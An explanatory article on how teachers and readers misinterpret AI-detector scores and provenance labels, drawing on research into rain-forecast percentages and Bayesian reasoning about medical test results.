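# How people misread AI-authorship scores and provenance labels

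## What an AI-authorship score says and what it leaves out

An AI detector is a program that estimates whether a person or a machine produced a piece of text, an image or a recording. Teachers use detectors to check essays, editors use them to check submissions, and some platforms show the results to readers. The detector score is the number the program gives, usually a percentage. Provenance labels are short notices, such as "AI-generated" or "Made with AI", that platforms and publishers attach to content to indicate how it was made.

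To interpret a score, a reader needs to know what the percentage refers to, how often the tool flags human work by mistake, and how common machine-made work is among the items it checks. The percentage alone doesn't include this information. Researchers have often measured the accuracy of text detectors but have seldom tested how people interpret the reports, so much of the evidence on misreading comes from research on weather forecasts, medical tests and deepfake images. The meaning of the scores is easier to establish, because the companies that sell text detectors publish explanations of them and researchers have worked out the mathematics.

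### What "98%" could refer to

In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) imagines an instructor who pastes a biology student's essay into a detector and sees "98% AI-generated". If the assignment ruled out AI, the instructor may be close to accusing the student. Yet the number could mean at least four things. It could be the chance that a machine wrote the essay, or the AI share, which is the estimated fraction of the text that a machine wrote. It could also be a model's raw score, rescaled to look like a probability, or a rank, meaning that the essay scored higher than 98% of some collection of other texts. The reference class, which is the set of things a percentage is a percentage of, changes from essays to sentences to comparison texts depending on the meaning. Schnell expects most readers to take the number as the chance that the essay came from AI, though he offers no data on readers.

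Companies that sell detectors disagree on whether a score should show the detector's confidence or the share of the text that is AI. GPTZero says on a help page updated in October 2026 that its percentage is the model's confidence in its classification of the entire text as AI, human or mixed, and warns customers not to read "100% AI" as a count of sentences. Pangram's *What does your AI detection score mean?* (2026) says a score of 50% means that half of the document contains AI-generated or AI-assisted writing, and 30% on a ten-page paper points to about three pages. Originality.ai's *Is That Text AI or Not* defines the score in one passage as the percentage of the text that is likely AI, and in a table further down as the confidence that a text is likely AI.

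The difference between a detector's confidence and the share of a text it attributes to AI matters most in the middle of the scale. In *How the Best AI Detector Provides Interpretable Scores*, on GPTZero's blog, Adam points out that "50%" could mean that the detector can't tell whether a machine wrote the text or that half the text is machine-written. An instructor should not act on the first kind of score, but the second may be a firm finding that a machine wrote five pages out of ten.

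A subtler mistake is to read a text's rank among human-written texts as the probability that AI wrote it. *How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) compares a text's score with the scores of human-written texts of the same length and calculates the share that score at least as high, adding one to both counts so that the share is never zero. If that share is 2% for an essay, the essay outranks 98% of human writing, but that doesn't mean it has a 98% chance of being AI-written. About 2% of human-written essays also score that high, so an instructor who reads 500 of them in a year should expect about ten such scores, whether or not anyone else in the class uses AI.

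### From text to score to flag

In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024) describe how they trained a commercial detector. They started with about 28 million human-written documents from 2021 or earlier, had language models write counterparts to some of these on the same subjects, and trained a neural network to tell the two apart. They then ran the partly trained network on more human writing, added the texts it mistook for AI to the training set along with new machine-written counterparts, and trained again. A network trained this way returns a number for each new text it is given.

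Pangram cuts a text into segments, scores each one, and then produces an overall score and a label, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025). An AI share is therefore a tally of guesses about individual segments. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that the percentages in its own trials of Pangram are detector outputs, and that nobody has independently established what proportion of the text a machine wrote.

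A network's score can be read as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that among items given 80%, about 80% are AI-made. GPTZero adjusts its model's output after training to improve calibration, according to Adam, who concedes that perfect calibration is nearly impossible. Unless calibration has been checked, a score of 0.98 means only that the text scored higher than one with 0.97. People often still read the number as the detector's degree of certainty, which *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) calls potentially misleading.

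To turn a score into a verdict, a tool or its user sets a threshold and treats any item that scores above it as AI-made. Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) show how developers can choose a threshold in *IdeaLens*, a detector of machine-generated ideas. They scored 80,000 human-written documents and set the threshold at the score that only 1% of them exceeded. They add that a threshold means little without its false-alarm rate, and results for older open detectors support this. *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces figures from RAID, a large detection benchmark, that show how often detectors flag human texts when a user simply picks 0.5 as the threshold. Binoculars flags none, Fast-DetectGPT flags 23%, and LLMDet flags 96%. For another detector, GLTR, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 cuts the share of human texts flagged from 99.3% to 0.05%.

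Even with a single tool, one threshold does not suit every text. Janga and Zhan set thresholds to flag 5% of human passages of 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), then applied them to passages of ten tokens. The detector Binoculars flagged 29% of the human passages. Another detector, based on how predictable the words are to a language model, flagged 1%, but it could catch hardly any machine text at that length. Janga and Zhan recommend setting a separate threshold for each range of lengths and reporting insufficient evidence where the tool would miss too much machine text.

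Raising the threshold flags fewer honest writers but misses more machine text. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a brief on research by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago, treats the choice of threshold as a policy decision, since a school and a spam filter can reasonably tolerate different errors. Pangram tells its customers that no universal number calls for action, though it suggests that scores above 60% often warrant a conversation with the writer. Pangram's 60% refers to the share of the text that is AI-written, while GPTZero's percentage measures confidence, so a teacher who applied the same cutoff to GPTZero would be setting a different rule.

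### What a flag is worth

Two figures describe how a detector performs. Sensitivity is the share of AI-made items that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human-made items that it wrongly flags. Testers measure both using texts whose origin they already know. The instructor has a flagged text and wants to know its origin, so she needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged items that are AI-made. To calculate it, she needs the first two figures and the base rate, which is the share of all items in the group, flagged or not, that are AI-made.

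Bayes' rule connects them. In words: take the AI-made items that the tool flags, and divide by everything that it flags. As a formula:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Counting essays is easier. If 2% of 10,000 essays are AI-made, a detector with 95% sensitivity flags 190 of those 200. With a 1% false positive rate, it also flags 98 of the 9,800 human essays. Of the 288 flags, 190 are correct, or 66%. Counts like these, all drawn from one population, are called natural frequencies. The next two rows of the table change only the base rate, and the last row returns to a 2% base rate with a far lower false positive rate.

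| False positive rate | Base rate | AI-made essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 190 | 98 | 66% |
| 1% | 12% | 1,140 | 88 | 93% |
| 1% | 50% | 4,750 | 50 | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 190 | about 1 | over 99% |

Someone who hears that the detector "catches 95%" and takes every flag as 95% certain makes the same mistake in all four rows. With a 1% false positive rate, they trust the flag far too much at a 2% base rate and slightly too little at 50%. The same confusion is familiar from medical testing. The error is larger in Schnell's example, where sensitivity is 95%, the false positive rate is 5% and the base rate is 1%. There, 95 of 590 flags are right, about 16%.

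Whether most flags are false depends on the tool, so it would be the opposite error to generalize from an example like Schnell's. A flag multiplies the odds that an essay is AI-made by the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. For the detector in the first three rows, the multiplier is 95. With a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, it would be 9,500, and most flags would be wrong only if fewer than one essay in 9,000 were AI-made.

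Detectors now reach such rates. Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Pangram 4 Technical Report*, give a false positive rate of 0.0041%, about one document in 24,000. That is the company's own figure, but it has outside support. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), whose team includes one Pangram employee, tested version 4.1 on 9,687 human-written English texts in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*. It flagged none, and Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. Both caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts. Zero errors in 9,687 texts is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, so the last decimal places of Pangram's figure deserve little weight. Even at that rate, nearly 99% of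 flags would be right if 2% of the texts checked were AI-generated.

These figures hold for texts like those in the tests. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 news articles that were published after the models' release and that Pangram classified as human. Desai and colleagues could not establish who wrote the articles, so some of those flags may be correct. If all were errors, and the same rate applied to the 10,000 essays at a 2% base rate, about four in five flags would be correct. Kharisma (2026) points out in *Pangram 4 review* that Pangram's headline rate applies to long English texts in complete sentences and that texts under 50 words are out of scope. Rates also differ between groups of writers. Weaker tools are still around. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, Ozaman (2026) tested openly available detectors on Kazakh and found that Fakespot flagged 25.5% of human passages and TMR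 flagged 81.4%. Ozaman estimates that 93% of Fakespot's flags and 97% of TMR's would fall on honest writers.

A false positive rate can also mislead when someone converts it into a count of wrongly flagged papers. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do) describes how Vanderbilt University took the 1% rate that Turnitin, a plagiarism-checking company, reported for its detector and applied it to the roughly 75,000 papers the university had checked in a year. Vanderbilt calculated that about 750 student papers would have been wrongly flagged. That figure is a sound measure of harm if nearly all the papers were written by humans. But it doesn't show how likely a flagged paper is to be AI-written, because it leaves out the correct flags. If 2% of the papers were AI-written and the detector caught 95% of them, there would have been 1,425 correct flags.

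The base rate matters just as much when the tool reports a probability instead of a flag. Suppose a detector is perfectly calibrated on a collection of texts in which half are AI-made, and it gives an essay 98%. Its evidence favours AI by 49 to 1. In a class where 2% of essays are AI-made, the odds of AI authorship before the check are 1 to 49. Multiplying the two gives even odds, so the same evidence implies a probability of only 50%. Schnell makes the general point that a detector calibrated on equal numbers of human and AI texts need not give calibrated probabilities in a classroom with a different mix. GPTZero's verbal grades have the same limitation. The company gives an error rate of less than 2% for "highly confident" results and around 10% for "moderately confident" ones, but these rates can hold only for a mix of documents similar to the one GPTZero used to measure them.

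### What counts as AI use

All of this depends on a base rate, and an instructor who looked for one would find several. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports a December 2025 poll of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates for the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank. In the poll, 94% said they had used generative AI to help with assessed work. Most used it to have concepts explained. A quarter had generated text and edited it before including it, and 12% had put AI-generated text directly into assessed work, up from 8% a year earlier and 3% in 2024.

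So the base rate could be 94% or 12%, depending on what the instructor means by AI use. It could also be much lower than 12%, because HEPI asked students what they had *ever* done. If each student in the 12% had pasted AI text into one assignment out of ten, and nobody else had, 1.2% of the essays would contain it, and a little over half of the flags from the detector with the 1% false positive rate would be correct. The survey figure is also probably too low, because students were reporting their own conduct, which many universities punish.

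The definition of AI use affects a detector's sensitivity as well as the base rate, so it would be a mistake to put 94% into the formula and leave the sensitivity at 95%. A student who asked a chatbot to explain osmosis and then wrote the essay alone counts among the 94%, and no detector can be expected to catch her. Desai and colleagues' results on a sample of 860 documents show this effect. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model in their comparison, recognised 96.5% of texts in which both the ideas and the prose came from a machine. It recognised 81% when a person had supplied the ideas and a model had written, rewritten or polished the prose. ProseLens, a specialised detector, fell from 93% to 48%. In the most lightly polished version in one dataset, the model changed a median of 2% of the words. The benchmark counts such texts as AI prose, but Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label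 only when the editing passes a certain amount, so Desai and colleagues declined to score Pangram on them.

Schnell regards the ambiguity of "AI-written" as a more basic difficulty than accuracy. One writer has a chatbot correct the grammar, another accepts its outline but writes every sentence, and a third supplies the argument and rewrites a machine's draft paragraph by paragraph. Whether any of these essays is "AI-written" depends on whether the term refers to the words, the first draft, the structure or the ideas. A detector's developers choose a definition when they label the training texts, and it may have little to do with the rule the instructor wants to enforce. Even a correct flag doesn't establish that a student broke the rules. Moving from "this prose resembles machine output" to "a machine produced it", then to "this student used the machine", and finally to "the student broke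 the rules" requires evidence at each step that the prose alone cannot supply.

### Why some error remains

Could a good enough detector make the false positive rate zero? Schnell's answer is that it could only if people and machines never produced the same text. His argument starts by giving the detector every advantage. Suppose that each essay comes either from a human source or from an AI source, that the two are equally likely, and that the detector knows exactly how probable every possible text is under each of them. The best it can do is to name the source under which the essay is more probable. It will be wrong whenever the essay in fact came from the less probable one. For any given text, that contributes half of the smaller of the two probabilities to the overall error. Adding up over all possible texts gives

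smallest possible error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sources are. It is 0 when they produce every text with the same probability, and 1 when no text that one can produce could ever come from the other. If TV is 0.96, even the ideal detector errs on 2% of texts. A change of threshold will trade false alarms for misses, but no setting brings the total below that floor. Certainty about a single essay is equally demanding. For the chance of AI to reach 100%, a human being would have to be incapable of writing that essay, which Schnell calls an audacious claim for ordinary prose.

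The argument proves that detectors have a minimum error rate, but the size of that minimum has to be measured. Recent test results put a limit on it, because a detector's sensitivity can't exceed its false positive rate by more than TV. A tool that catches 97% of AI texts and flags 0.01% of human ones shows that TV is at least about 0.97 for the kinds of text in the test. The minimum error is then at most about 1.5% when both sources are equally likely. The overlap between fully human and fully AI prose is real but small, at least in English and at the length of a typical article, and it grows when texts are shorter. Janga and Zhan estimate that a detector using a simple predictability score would need a passage of about 1,100 tokens to catch 80% of machine text at a 5% false positive rate. Schnell notes that lengthening a text can't make an ideal detector less accurate, because the longer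 text contains everything in the shorter one.

Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same inequality. He argues that there is no single human source, because every student writes differently and some write much as a machine does. If 10% of students are within a distance of 0.05 of AI output, then any detector that catches 80% of AI essays must wrongly flag at least 7.5% of honest work on average. The mathematics is right, but Garland chose the 10% as an illustration, to match the high error rates in earlier studies. The inequality can also put an upper limit on that share using current numbers. If a detector catches 97% of AI texts and flags fewer than one human text in a thousand, then at most about 0.1% of writers in the population that supplied those texts can be that close to AI output. A particular class may contain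 more of them than a benchmark does, and universities could find out by measuring false positives among their own students, as Garland proposes.

### Where provenance labels come from

According to Schnell, giving the checker something besides finished prose could also lower the floor. Provenance labels often rely on such evidence, and they have four main sources. Metadata is information that travels with a file. A camera or an editing program uses it to record how someone made or altered the file, sometimes under a cryptographic signature. A watermark is a hidden signal that an AI system adds to its output as it generates it. A declaration is the creator's own statement. Detection is an estimate from the content itself, so it has all the properties of a detector score, even when the label shows only a word.

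The four methods fail in different ways. As Schnell notes, a valid signature on a metadata record does not establish that the recorded history is true or complete. A watermark check is a statistical test whose designers can calculate its false positive rate from theory. Like other tests, it loses power on short texts. A declaration is as reliable as the person who makes it. Detection needs no cooperation from the writer or the software that produced the text, and it may be all an instructor has when an essay arrives as plain words.

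## Rain forecasts: a percentage of what?

The US National Weather Service began adding percentages to its public rain forecasts in 1965. Researchers have since asked people many times what "a 30% chance of rain" means to them. The answers are a useful guide to how people may read an AI-detector score, although the studies only asked about weather forecasts.

According to the National Weather Service's *What Does Probability of Precipitation Mean?*, the percentage in a rain forecast is the chance that at least 0.01 inch of rain, or the equivalent in melted snow, will fall at a given point during a stated period of 1 to 12 hours. It therefore applies to one place, such as the listener's house. It doesn't measure how long the rain will last or how much of the region will get wet, and it may not rain at all.

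One day's weather can't confirm or refute a 30% forecast. Forecasters have to check it against a set of days, called the percentage's reference class.

Few listeners know any of this. The National Weather Service's *Precipitation Probability* calls the probability of rain one of the least understood parts of a forecast. Connecticut Public (2014) carried an interview with Vankita Brown, a social scientist at the service who studied how the public interprets forecasts. She herself wasn't sure how to interpret a 20% chance of rain.

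### The probability or the event

By the late 1970s some meteorologists wanted to drop the percentages, because surveys had found that many people couldn't say what the numbers meant. Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) argued in *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts* that those surveys had mixed up two possible mistakes. A listener can misunderstand the probability, or understand it but be wrong about which event it refers to. To test the two separately, the researchers gave a questionnaire to 79 people in Eugene, Oregon, most of them college students.

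The respondents understood the probabilities well. For a forecast of 20%, 65% recognised that the odds against rain were 8 to 2. Another 21% answered that it would rain on exactly two of ten such occasions, which is wrong only because of the word "exactly". But when asked which event a 30% forecast referred to, only 39% chose rain at any one particular point, while 56% chose rain somewhere in the forecast area.

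Those two events can have very different probabilities. If ten towns each had an independent 30% chance of rain, the chance of rain in at least one of them would be 97%. (Neighbouring towns tend to get wet together, so the real gap is smaller.)

Murphy and colleagues also asked about a forecast without a number, "precipitation is likely today", and only 28% gave the point reading. The difference from 39% could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that words would have been clearer. Two-thirds of the respondents said a numerical forecast would be the most useful. Murphy and colleagues acknowledged that the sample was small and unrepresentative, though in pre-tests in four other American cities, 43% of about 240 people also took the percentage to refer to an area.

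### Days, hours or square miles

Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, blame the missing reference class. Their example is a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one, but many of his patients thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. When a percentage comes without a reference class, listeners supply one from their own point of view, and neither they nor the speaker notices the mismatch.

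In the autumn of 2002, researchers surveyed 750 people in public places in five cities. Each person chose the best and the worst of three explanations of a 30% chance of rain tomorrow: it will rain on 30% of days like tomorrow, it will rain tomorrow for 30% of the time, or it will rain tomorrow in 30% of the region. The researchers counted the first explanation as correct.

| City | People surveyed | Rain percentages in the mass media | Most popular reading |
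|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 103 | since 1965 | share of days (about two-thirds) |
| Amsterdam | 117 | since 1975 | share of time |
| Berlin | 219 | since the late 1980s | share of time |
| Milan | 203 | only on the internet | share of time |
| Athens | 108 | none | share of time, with choices fairly even |

In the European cities, between a fifth and a third of people chose the share of days, and people there most often rejected that reading as the worst. One person in Milan called it "most absurd". The error is serious because anyone who takes 30% as a share of the time or the region believes that it will definitely rain. When people explained the forecast in their own words, several in New York and Berlin thought it meant that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain.

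People had learned little from long exposure to the percentages. Those in Amsterdam had seen them for decades longer than those in Athens but did not consistently understand them better. Across individuals, the correlation between choosing the "share of days" interpretation and the proportion of their life spent with such forecasts was only 0.2. Official explanations sometimes added to the confusion. On its website, the Dutch weather institute introduced the percentage as a measure of the meteorologist's certainty, but then explained 30–70% as "possible" and "in some places". Originality.ai similarly gives two conflicting definitions of its detector score.

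Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend that forecasts explicitly rule out the wrong readings and explain that when meteorologists predict a 30% chance of rain, at least a trace falls the next day in three out of ten cases. This wording supplies the reference class, but a complete explanation would also specify the place, which most people in Eugene got wrong.

### How much of the confusion comes from the question

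Survey results depend heavily on which answers people can choose from. In Eugene, where the correct option was long and included the phrase "for example, at your house", only about 3% of people chose the share of time and 3% chose the share of the area. *Not as gloomy as we thought* (2018) argues that "days like tomorrow" is such an awkward phrase that people avoid it even when they understand the forecast. In its first study, 92 Americans rated five explanations, and they rated the "days like tomorrow" explanation the hardest to understand and imagine, the least useful and the least correct.

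Its second study replaced the phrase with a reference to 30% of "the ensemble of tomorrow's forecasts", meaning computer simulations of the next day's weather. Of the people who picked one of the listed explanations, 67% chose the correct one, compared with 53% in an earlier study that used the "days" wording. Some of that gain may not be real, because the second study didn't offer "30% of meteorologists" as a separate answer. In a pilot test, 29% of people thought the new phrase referred to a count of forecasters, and people with that misconception could have picked the option that counted as correct. On another question in the second study, which is easier to interpret, 73% understood that it might not rain at all, while about a quarter were sure that it would.

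A YouGov poll from April 2023 has a similar weakness. It found that 63% of Americans correctly interpreted "Precipitation: 80%", but the correct option was "an 80% probability that it will rain tomorrow in your area". A person could match the words without knowing what they meant, and "in your area" has the same ambiguity that Murphy and colleagues had identified. By contrast, only 7% of people correctly answered both of the differently worded questions in a 2008 survey by Morss and colleagues. None of these figures alone shows what share of the public understands rain forecasts, but studies have repeatedly found that a sizeable minority, and in some samples a majority, treats a chance as an amount.

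Better wording can reduce the error but hasn't removed it. *Probability of Precipitation* (Joslyn, Nadav-Greenberg and Nichols, 2009) reports three experiments with more than 450 college students in the Pacific Northwest. According to the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009), each student in the first experiment saw a forecast with a cloud icon, a pie chart or a bar graph, then answered how long it would rain and over how much of the region. The forecast contained neither piece of information, and 43% of the students correctly said so for both questions. Students who answered wrongly were more likely to say they would take an umbrella or wear a hooded jacket.

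The third experiment compared an ordinary forecast with one that also gave the chance of no rain and one with a pie chart underneath. Overall, 52% of the students answered correctly. Stating the chance of no rain significantly lowered the odds of an error, which Joslyn attributes to the explicit reminder that it might stay dry. The pictures in the first experiment had left more than half of the students confused.

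### Decisions made with a number

People who can't define a percentage may still be able to use it. Joslyn and her students tested this by giving people decisions to make. In LeClerc's 2014 dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, which Joslyn supervised, 304 students played the manager of a road maintenance company through 120 simulated winter days. Each day they either spent $1,000 on salting the roads or risked a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. They saw the actual temperature after every decision and could win a little real money.

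All the students saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature, such as 35°F. One group saw nothing else. A second group also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage, and a third saw it as a frequency, such as "20 out of 100 days like this". The last group got a recommendation to salt or not to salt. Salting is worthwhile when the expected penalty exceeds the cost of the salt:

chance of freezing × $6,000 > $1,000, or a chance above about 17%

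The recommendations followed this rule, so a student who simply obeyed them would have made the best choice every day.

LeClerc scored each choice by its expected cost, to take luck out of the results, and compared it with the best possible choice. Among the 150 students who began with the more accurate set of forecasts, those who saw only a temperature lost an average of $330 a day relative to the best choices. The loss was $293 with recommendations, $223 with percentages and $205 with frequencies. Students did clearly better with percentages or frequencies than with the temperature alone. They also did better with frequencies than with recommendations, but the difference between percentages and recommendations was not statistically significant. Students who saw percentages or frequencies also trusted the forecasts more than those who saw only a temperature.

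The yes-or-no advice worked surprisingly badly, even though it was always right on average. The temperature stayed above freezing on many of the days when the advice was to salt, and most students stopped following it. In a second experiment, some students received an explanation of the arithmetic behind the advice and others an explanation of its long-run benefits, but neither explanation improved their decisions. In a third, students who received advice together with a percentage or a frequency did better than students who saw only a temperature. No group received only the advice or only the percentage or frequency, so the experiment doesn't show how much combining them adds.

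Percentages didn't always help. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, students who saw percentages failed to salt on 65% of days, compared with 51% for students who saw only the temperature. They apparently felt that a one-in-five risk was too small to justify paying for salt. Percentages also gave students no advantage when the less accurate forecasts came first. Even so, Joslyn (2021) concludes from this line of research, in *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions*, that numerical estimates help people tell when they need to take precautions, and that the benefit doesn't depend on higher education.

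These results are compatible with the surveys. The forecast in the salting task was for a precisely defined event, a temperature of 32°F or below, and the penalty depended on that same event, so nobody had to guess what the percentage referred to. That is probably why adding "days like this" made no significant difference to decisions. The case for showing people a probability is therefore strong where they know which event it refers to.

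### What "30% AI" could mean

The two main readings of "30% AI" are like the readings of a 30% rain forecast. Reading it as the share of a text that is AI-made is like expecting rain for 30% of the time or over 30% of the region. Reading it as a calibrated chance is like expecting rain on 30% of days like the one forecast. On that reading, about 30 of 100 similar texts with the same score are AI-made.

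Reading the percentage as a share is wrong for rain forecasts and for GPTZero's scores, but right for Pangram's. A teacher who reads a 30% chance as a share will conclude that the student certainly used AI, for about a third of the essay. A teacher who reads a 30% share as a chance will conclude that the student probably didn't use AI, even though the detector attributed several pages to a machine. Murphy and colleagues' distinction between a point and an area also applies to essays. Each sentence may have only a small chance of being machine-written while the chance that a machine wrote at least one is large.

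The confusion matters for decisions too. Suppose an instructor thinks a wrongful accusation is 19 times as bad as a missed case. By the same reasoning as in the salting task, she should accuse a student only when the chance of AI authorship is above 95%. She can compare a calibrated probability with that threshold, but not an AI share of 95%, because the share estimates how much of the essay is machine-written, not how likely that estimate is to be wrong.

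Joslyn's remedy of adding the chance of no rain would need some care with AI-authorship scores. The apparent equivalent, "30% AI, 70% human", could describe shares of the text just as well as chances. "A 70% chance that a person wrote all of it" would rule out the share reading, but it would be accurate only if the detector had estimated that chance. Whether teachers would understand this wording better would need to be tested with them.

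Forecast users also get feedback that detector users usually lack. By the next evening they know whether it rained, and over a few months they can get a feel for how often it rains after a 30% forecast, even if they could never define the percentage. LeClerc's students got the same feedback within seconds. A teacher who questions a student about a flagged essay may get a denial, which honest and dishonest students would both give, and she rarely learns about the machine-written essays that the detector missed. She could misread the same score for years without being corrected.

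## Medical tests: how people misjudge a positive result

A medical test usually comes back as positive or negative, much as a detector either flags an essay or doesn't. Unlike a rain forecast, such a result doesn't give a probability, so the doctor has to judge how likely it is to be right. Psychologists have studied this judgement since the 1970s, mostly by giving people short written problems. None of the experiments described here used a text detector, but the same arithmetic applies to a flagged essay.

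### The Harvard problem

In 1978 Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys gave a short problem to 60 people at four Harvard teaching hospitals, with equal numbers of attending physicians, interns and medical students in their fourth year. The researchers described a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test for it that has a false positive rate of 5%. They asked how likely a person who tests positive is to have the disease, if you know nothing about the person's symptoms. The answer is about 2%. *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (Mike and Hazzan, 2022) reports that only 18% of the 60 gave that answer.

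The question leaves out the test's sensitivity, so suppose the test catches every case. Among 1,000 people, one is ill and tests positive. Of the 999 healthy people, 5%, or about 50, also test positive. Only one of the roughly 51 people who test positive is therefore ill. With a lower sensitivity, that share would be even smaller.

A common wrong answer to problems like this is 95%. People who give this answer start from the true statement that the test is wrong about 5% of healthy people. They wrongly infer that a positive result has a 5% chance of being wrong, and so conclude that the patient is 95% likely to be ill. The 5% is a share of the healthy people (50 out of 999), but the doctor needs to know what share of the positive results come from healthy people (50 out of 51, or 98%). An instructor makes the same mistake if she hears that a detector flags 5% of essays written by people and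 concludes that 5% of flagged essays were written by people.

People also confuse the predictive value of a test with its sensitivity. In a well-known problem about mammograms, 1% of women have breast cancer, and the test catches 80% of cancers but gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. A woman with a positive result has a 7.8% chance of having cancer. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) cites a 1982 report by Eddy in which 95 out of 100 physicians put the chance between 70% and 80%. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* describes the same confusion in later research, where clinicians who worked from percentages got the answer right only 10% of the time.

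These problems all involve rare diseases, so the error looks dramatic. With AI detectors, the size of the error depends on the base rate, and even a very accurate detector doesn't remove it. Suppose an instructor hears of a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 and takes it as the chance that a flagged student is innocent. If 2% of essays are AI-made, that chance is about 1 in 200. The flag is still strong evidence, but she has underestimated the risk of a wrongful accusation by a factor of about 50.

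### Counts in place of percentages

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argued that people fail partly because percentages make this kind of problem hard. They imagine an old doctor in a society without writing. She has seen 1,000 people in her life, and 10 of them had a certain disease. Eight of those 10 had a particular symptom, and so did 95 of the 990 healthy people. To estimate the chance that a new patient with the symptom has the disease, she only has to add 8 and 95, then divide 8 by the total of 103. The answer is 7.8%, the same as in the mammogram problem. She doesn't have to think about the base rate, because her counts already include it.

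The advantage of natural frequencies depends on taking all the counts from one population. "1 out of 100 women has cancer" and "80 out of 100 women with cancer test positive" also look like counts, but each refers to a different group of 100, so the reader still has to multiply.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage tested the idea on 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' rule. Each student worked through 15 problems in two versions, one with percentages and one with natural frequencies. An answer counted as right only if the number was exact, apart from rounding, and the student's written working showed a valid method. Students got 16% of answers right with percentages and 46% with natural frequencies. When the problems supplied some of the intermediate results, the figures were 28% and 50%.

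The students' working shows that some of them did use the base rate. Of 433 answers to the standard percentage problems, 99 gave the sensitivity or a number close to it, and another 30 subtracted the false positive rate from the sensitivity. But 39 multiplied the base rate by the sensitivity and stopped there, which gives an answer that is too low. An instructor who did this with a 2% base rate and 95% sensitivity would get 1.9% and conclude that a flagged student was almost certainly innocent.

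Other researchers have found similar gains. Mike and Hazzan report that 56% of participants solved the Harvard problem when Cosmides and Tooby rewrote it with counts. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, medical students averaged 7% correct answers with percentages and 45% with natural frequencies over four diagnostic tasks.

The best overall estimate is lower, and comes from McDowell and Jacobs's 2017 meta-analysis of 226 results from 35 papers, reprinted in *On the Significance of Information* (Jacobs, 2021). For a basic study, with no diagram or other help, they estimate that 4% of people (uncertainty range 1–14%) find the right answer when the problem uses percentages, and 24% (13–40%) when it uses natural frequencies. Results for natural frequencies in individual experiments ranged from 2% to 90%, so the wording of the problem and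 the choice of participants matter a great deal.

### Why most people still fail

Natural frequencies help considerably, but even with them about three-quarters of people get the answer wrong. Some of those wrong answers are close to correct. A teacher who put the chance at 60% when it was 66% would fail most of these tests but would still understand the flag well enough to act sensibly.

Many people don't use the counts. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, gave two problems to 180 students at the University of Regensburg, most of them training to teach mathematics, and asked them to write down their calculations. When a problem used natural frequencies, 49% of the students turned the counts back into probabilities. Of those who did, 9% got the answer right, compared with 61% of those who worked with the counts.

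Weber and colleagues blame habit, because German schools teach students to solve such problems with probabilities. The students chose their own method, but the better mathematicians don't seem to have preferred the counts, as the strongest group was no more likely to use them than the rest. The question may have encouraged the conversion, since it asked for a "proportion", which many people would express as a percentage.

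Psychologists also disagree about why counts help. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026) review two main accounts in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*. According to the ecological account, which Gigerenzer and Hoffrage favour, people evolved to learn from events they could count, and counts also shorten the arithmetic. According to the nested-sets account, counts help because they show which group is part of which, so anything else that showed this clearly would help as much.

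Some of the evidence favours the nested-sets account. Sirota and colleagues trained one group of students with frequencies and another with chances, and gave both groups diagrams. Between 64% and 74% of answers were right after training and about 55% a week later, with no sign of a difference between the groups. Both accounts lead to much the same advice for someone writing a detector notice, which is to show the flagged essays as one group and divide it into human and AI work.

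Neither account predicts that everyone will benefit equally. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009), a study of 342 college students, found that natural frequencies helped mainly the students who were good with numbers. This is a problem for notices aimed at the general public, because the readers who most need help may benefit least from natural frequencies.

### Diagrams and training

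In the meta-analysis, adding a diagram had a larger effect than any other change to the problem. McDowell and Jacobs estimate that it raises success from 4% to 26% with percentages and from 24% to 47% with natural frequencies. A percentage problem with a diagram is therefore about as easy as a natural-frequency problem without one. There were too few studies to show which kind of diagram works best, and some well-designed diagrams have helped little. In one experiment that McDowell and Jacobs describe, only 20% of people succeeded even with the two best designs.

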